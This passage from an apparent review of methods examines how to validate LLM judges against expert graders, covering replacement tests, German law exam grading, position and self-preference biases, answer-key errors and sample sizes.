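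*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which includes tests on summaries of computer code, found that when human graders disagree, pooling their verdicts into one label often makes judges appear to match or surpass people. The study of scientific laws also used pooled labels for its main figures, but it made the fairer comparison with each expert separately, where the judge's kappa was between 0.66 and 0.88.

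Pooling experts' grades can also hide that more than one grade is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem. For example, if one attorney scores a broad claim highly because it would stop more competitors, and another marks it down because an examiner is more likely to reject it, the average of their scores reflects neither attorney's opinion.

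A judge can agree with the majority more often than people do and still miss most of the problems it is meant to find. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models and people checked pairs of sentences from a language test. The models matched the majority of a separate group of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But 5.5% of the pairs had a type of problem that the check was meant to find. The models found 9% to 20% of these, while a single person found 47%.

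### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned the replacement argument into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people and the LLM judge grade the same 50 to 100 items.

1. Set aside one person. For each item, measure how far this person's score is from the other people's scores, and how far the judge's score is from those same scores.
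2. Work out the share of items on which the judge was at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person was at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Choose an allowance, ε, to reflect the judge's lower cost. The judge wins against this person if the data show that the person's share exceeds the judge's by less than ε.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
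5. Divide the number of people the judge won against by the total. The result is the *winning rate*, ω, and the judge passes if it is 0.5 or more.

Suppose three engineers give a report 60, 70 and 80 points, and the judge gives it 72. The first two engineers' scores average 65, which is 7 points from the judge's score and 15 from the third engineer's. The judge is also closer than the first engineer to the average of the other two engineers' scores. The second engineer's score equals the average of the other two, so the judge is closer in two of the three comparisons.

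The usual allowance is 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts, so a judge can fall further behind an expert than behind a skilled grader and still pass the test.

The test measures closeness to the other graders, which isn't quite the same as recognising quality. A judge could give every report the average score for the whole set without reading any of them. If the reports vary less in quality than the experts' scores for a single report do, this judge will usually be closer to the other experts than a real expert is. That happens when the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from differences between the documents, is below 0.5.

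The test also requires the same people to grade every item, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human grades for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha among the three falls. By default, it allows disagreement (1 minus alpha) to rise by 10%. Alpha may therefore fall by only 0.01 if the human graders' alpha is 0.90, but by 0.095 if it is 0.05, which would take it below zero.

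When a judge that answers at random joins two human graders, two of the three pairings agree only by chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its previous value. If alpha starts at 0.05, it drops by about 0.03, well within the loss the test allows. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random judge never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1 but began to pass below that. They recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

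They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. On one dataset, agreement among people had an alpha of 0.90, which fell to 0.57 when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of them. No model passed on that dataset. The datasets included news summaries and photographs but no patents or engineering documents.

### German law exams

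*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, makes the fullest use of the original test on expert writing. In a German law exam, the candidate names a rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion. A fluent answer can skip applying the terms to the facts, much as a fluent specification can leave out a link.

Nagl and colleagues checked their judges on 45 answers to 15 new cases. Each case had one answer written by a person unaided, one by another person using AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each answer without knowing its origin. They used the same rubric as the judge, with ten dimensions that add up to 100 points. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also received an expert's reference solution.

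The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same answer were 23.9 points apart on average. The pass mark is 50, so an answer that averages 55 could pass with one reviewer and fail with another. Such a spread is normal in German law. Nagl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams on an 18-point scale, and only 42% of the grades were within one point of that exam's average.

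On the 30 answers people wrote with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini's average score was 0.01 points below the reviewers'. But its errors on individual answers were large, typically 10.8 points above or below the reviewers' average. Its Pearson correlation with that average was 0.76, and its kappa for pass/fail decisions was 0.60.

If the reviewers' scores are roughly normally distributed, a range of 23.9 points among three reviewers implies a standard deviation of about 14, and a fourth reviewer would miss the average of the first three by about 13 points. The judge's average error of 10.8 points is therefore no worse than another reviewer's would have been, and perhaps slightly better. On the 15 model-written answers, its score bias was still only −0.5, but its average error rose to 13.1 points, its correlation fell to 0.64 and its kappa fell to 0.40. It gave all 15 answers the same score on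 at least one dimension of the rubric.

The table shows replacement test results for six judges, with ε set at 0.15, and each judge's score bias relative to the reviewers.

| Judge | Winning rate, human-written | Winning rate, model-written | Score bias, human-written | Score bias, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
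| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40 | 0.00 | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.20 | 0.00 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.00 | 0.00 | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Two judges passed when grading human-written answers, and none passed when grading model-written ones. This is discouraging because developers mostly use judges to grade what models write. When Nagl and colleagues used the case author's grade as the standard instead, GPT-5.4-mini again passed on the human-written answers and failed on the model-written ones.

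The small sample explains part of the failure. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 11 of the model-written answers, so the test counted a win only if a judge was closer by a very wide margin. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on these answers even though it did better on them than on the human-written ones. Averaged over the five reviewers, it was at least as close as the reviewer on 64% of the model-written answers and 54% of the human-written ones. For GPT-5.4-mini, the same figure fell from 62% on the human-written answers to 41% on the model-written ones, so its failure probably reflects worse grading.

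The two passes are no more certain. With five reviewers, the winning rate can change only in steps of 0.2, so one more lost comparison would have put either judge below the passing threshold. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate of 0.60 has an interval of 0.15 to 0.95. Half of the human-written group consists of answers written with AI help, and the reviewers' intraclass correlation on those answers was only 0.46, low enough that a judge giving every answer the same score could do well. Nagl and colleagues call the two passes a promising direction, not an established result.

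### Steady judges that are wrong

Consistent grades can make a language model look more trustworthy than experts who disagree with each other, even when those grades are inaccurate. When Nagl and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini three times on the same model-written answers, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, but its typical error on such answers was nearly four times as large.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined this problem on a much larger scale, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. It used three collections of general text: MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench covers areas such as mathematics and coding, and labels answers as objectively right or wrong. None of the three tests the grading of patents or engineering reports.

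Each judge compared the same pairs of answers several times and in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position in 69% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 62%, although both had a repeat reliability of at least 0.95. High repeatability does not rule out position bias, because a judge that always picked the first text would be perfectly repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no preference for either position.

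On MT-Bench, all 21 judges also had kappas 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below their raw agreement. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. Kappa's correction for chance explains only part of the gap. As with GPT-4's original MT-Bench figures, the rest probably comes from ties, which Norman and colleagues left out of the raw agreement but apparently kept in the kappa.

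The differences between benchmarks matter more for the replacement argument. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, where people stated preferences, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where answers were right or wrong. Its low score on MT-Bench may therefore reflect differences in people's preferences more than the quality of the judge. Llama 3.3 70B's kappa fell from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on JudgeBench, and its rank fell from fifth to twentieth. A firm that picked its judge by MT-Bench score could have chosen one that is poor at recognising errors.

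Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any judge, but Williams and colleagues found a strong one in three of five judges that scored clinical answers one at a time. The studies differ in both subject and format, so a developer would have to measure this preference on the documents to be graded.

### Judges that favour their own writing

If a judge prefers text from its own model, its agreement with experts will depend on who wrote the test documents. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers in the comparison of clinical AI tools, and BenGER reports a milder case, in which six judges graded the same answers from 12 models. GPT-5.4-mini scored its own answers 2.5 points above DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on average, while each of the other five judges scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers 5 to 11 points above GPT-5.4-mini's. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such preference and ranked its own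 answers fourth. Each model wrote only 15 answers, and GPT-5.4-mini may have favoured a style that its own answers happen to have.

Nagl and colleagues consider the effect limited, partly because the judges ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order (Spearman correlations with the main judge were at least 0.92). A correlation that high still allows one model to move up a place or two. They also take the main judge's lower agreement with people on model-written answers as evidence against favouritism, but a judge that inflated some models' answers would agree less with people too.

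Their data more clearly show a general leniency towards machine-written text. Five of the six judges graded model-written answers more leniently than human-written ones, with a gap of 11 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This leniency could have put AI systems above the human drafter in *Vibe Patenting*, and a check that used only human-written patents would miss it.

### Errors in the experts' own answers

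Experts sometimes get the reference answer wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and their solutions from specialists. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several of them. When the specialists rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and in each of these cases the corrected solution matched the model's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. The answers were numbers that a program could compare, so no judge was involved, but a judge can also mark a correct answer wrong when the experts' reference contains an error.

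*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) suggests that most of a model's apparent errors can be due to the benchmark or the grader. Experts re-examined 98 apparent errors on one set of physics questions and attributed 86 to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. On another set, they attributed 48 of 74 to the grader and the other 26 to the benchmark.

An answer key can also record the experts' decisions incorrectly. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, checked a published dataset of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases listed as having no violation belonged in that category. Most of the others were cases the court had declined to consider, and some had a violation that a keyword search had missed.

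Errors in the answer key can make a good judge look bad. If the experts' key is wrong on 10 of 100 documents, a perfect judge scores 90%, while a judge that makes only the same 10 mistakes scores 100%. Agreement between experts only partly guards against such errors, because two engineers who trained in the same firm may make the same mistake. Experts will find some errors by reviewing the cases where the judge disagreed with them, as they did in physics. They also need to review some of the cases where everyone agreed, to look for mistakes that the judge shares.

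### How many documents a check needs

Expert grades are scarce in specialised work. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) describes an industrial project with as few as 25 graded samples per model. Omar and colleagues' simulations suggest how many are enough. With 100 items and three human grades for each, their test accepted 88% of the judges that were truly better than the human graders, rising to 98% with 200 items. It accepted fewer than 5% of the judges that were worse throughout. In their experiments on real data, the typical judge that passed with 300 items needed only about 110 to pass.

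A hundred documents are too few to measure how well a judge catches rare faults. If 10 of 100 patent claims contain a false link and the judge catches 8, the interval for its catch rate runs from 44% to 97%. If it caught 40 of 50 faulty claims, the interval would narrow to about 66% to 90%. To get 50 faulty claims, the firm would have to collect about 500 claims at random or look for faulty ones on purpose.

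High agreement with experts can hide a judge's errors when most items have the same correct answer. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 descriptions. It had called every description faithful and missed all three that weren't, so its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested a judge that decides whether a citation is real. The first check gave 96% agreement, but a judge that called every citation real would have done as well. The researchers therefore drew a second sample of 150 with more fabrications. When the judge overruled a stricter program and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45. When it called one fabricated, it was right 48 times out of 60. Its main error was calling real citations fabricated, which the first check could not have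 revealed.

A sample with extra faults doesn't represent the firm's ordinary work, so its results need reweighting before anyone quotes an overall agreement rate. The developer also has to keep these documents separate from the ones used to adjust the prompt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares even informal adjustments on the test documents to cheating, because they make the judge look more accurate than it is. The same paper advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with people is below 0.2 (a correlation below about 0.45). The patent judge in *Vibe Patenting* would meet that threshold on only two of its five dimensions, figures and disclosure.

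### What a validation on technical documents should report

For a judge of patent claims or engineering reports, a sound validation would report at least the following.

- The experts' qualifications, how many of them graded each document, and whether they worked independently and without knowing who had written it.
- Agreement between single experts, and between the judge and single experts, on the same documents. Each criterion needs its own figures, with kappas and intervals, so that good results on components can't hide poor ones on relations.
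- The number of faulty documents in the sample, how many of them the judge caught, and how many sound ones it rejected.
- Score bias and average error, separately for human-written documents, machine-written documents and those from the judge's own model family.
- For comparisons of two drafts, the verdicts in both orders.
- How many disagreements the experts re-examined, how often they changed their own verdict, and what they found when they rechecked a sample of agreements.
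- The model version, prompt, rubric, scale, settings and pass mark, together with the reference and any other evidence the judge received.

The results of validating a model as a judge can go out of date. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a judge for search results, treats a validation as applying to only one combination of model, prompt, rubric, scale, settings and threshold. On that view, a firm that moves to a newer model needs to validate its judge again. Changes to the systems that write the documents matter too. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 among the models under test, and the researchers checked the judge on 21 of the new model's answers even though the judge had not changed.
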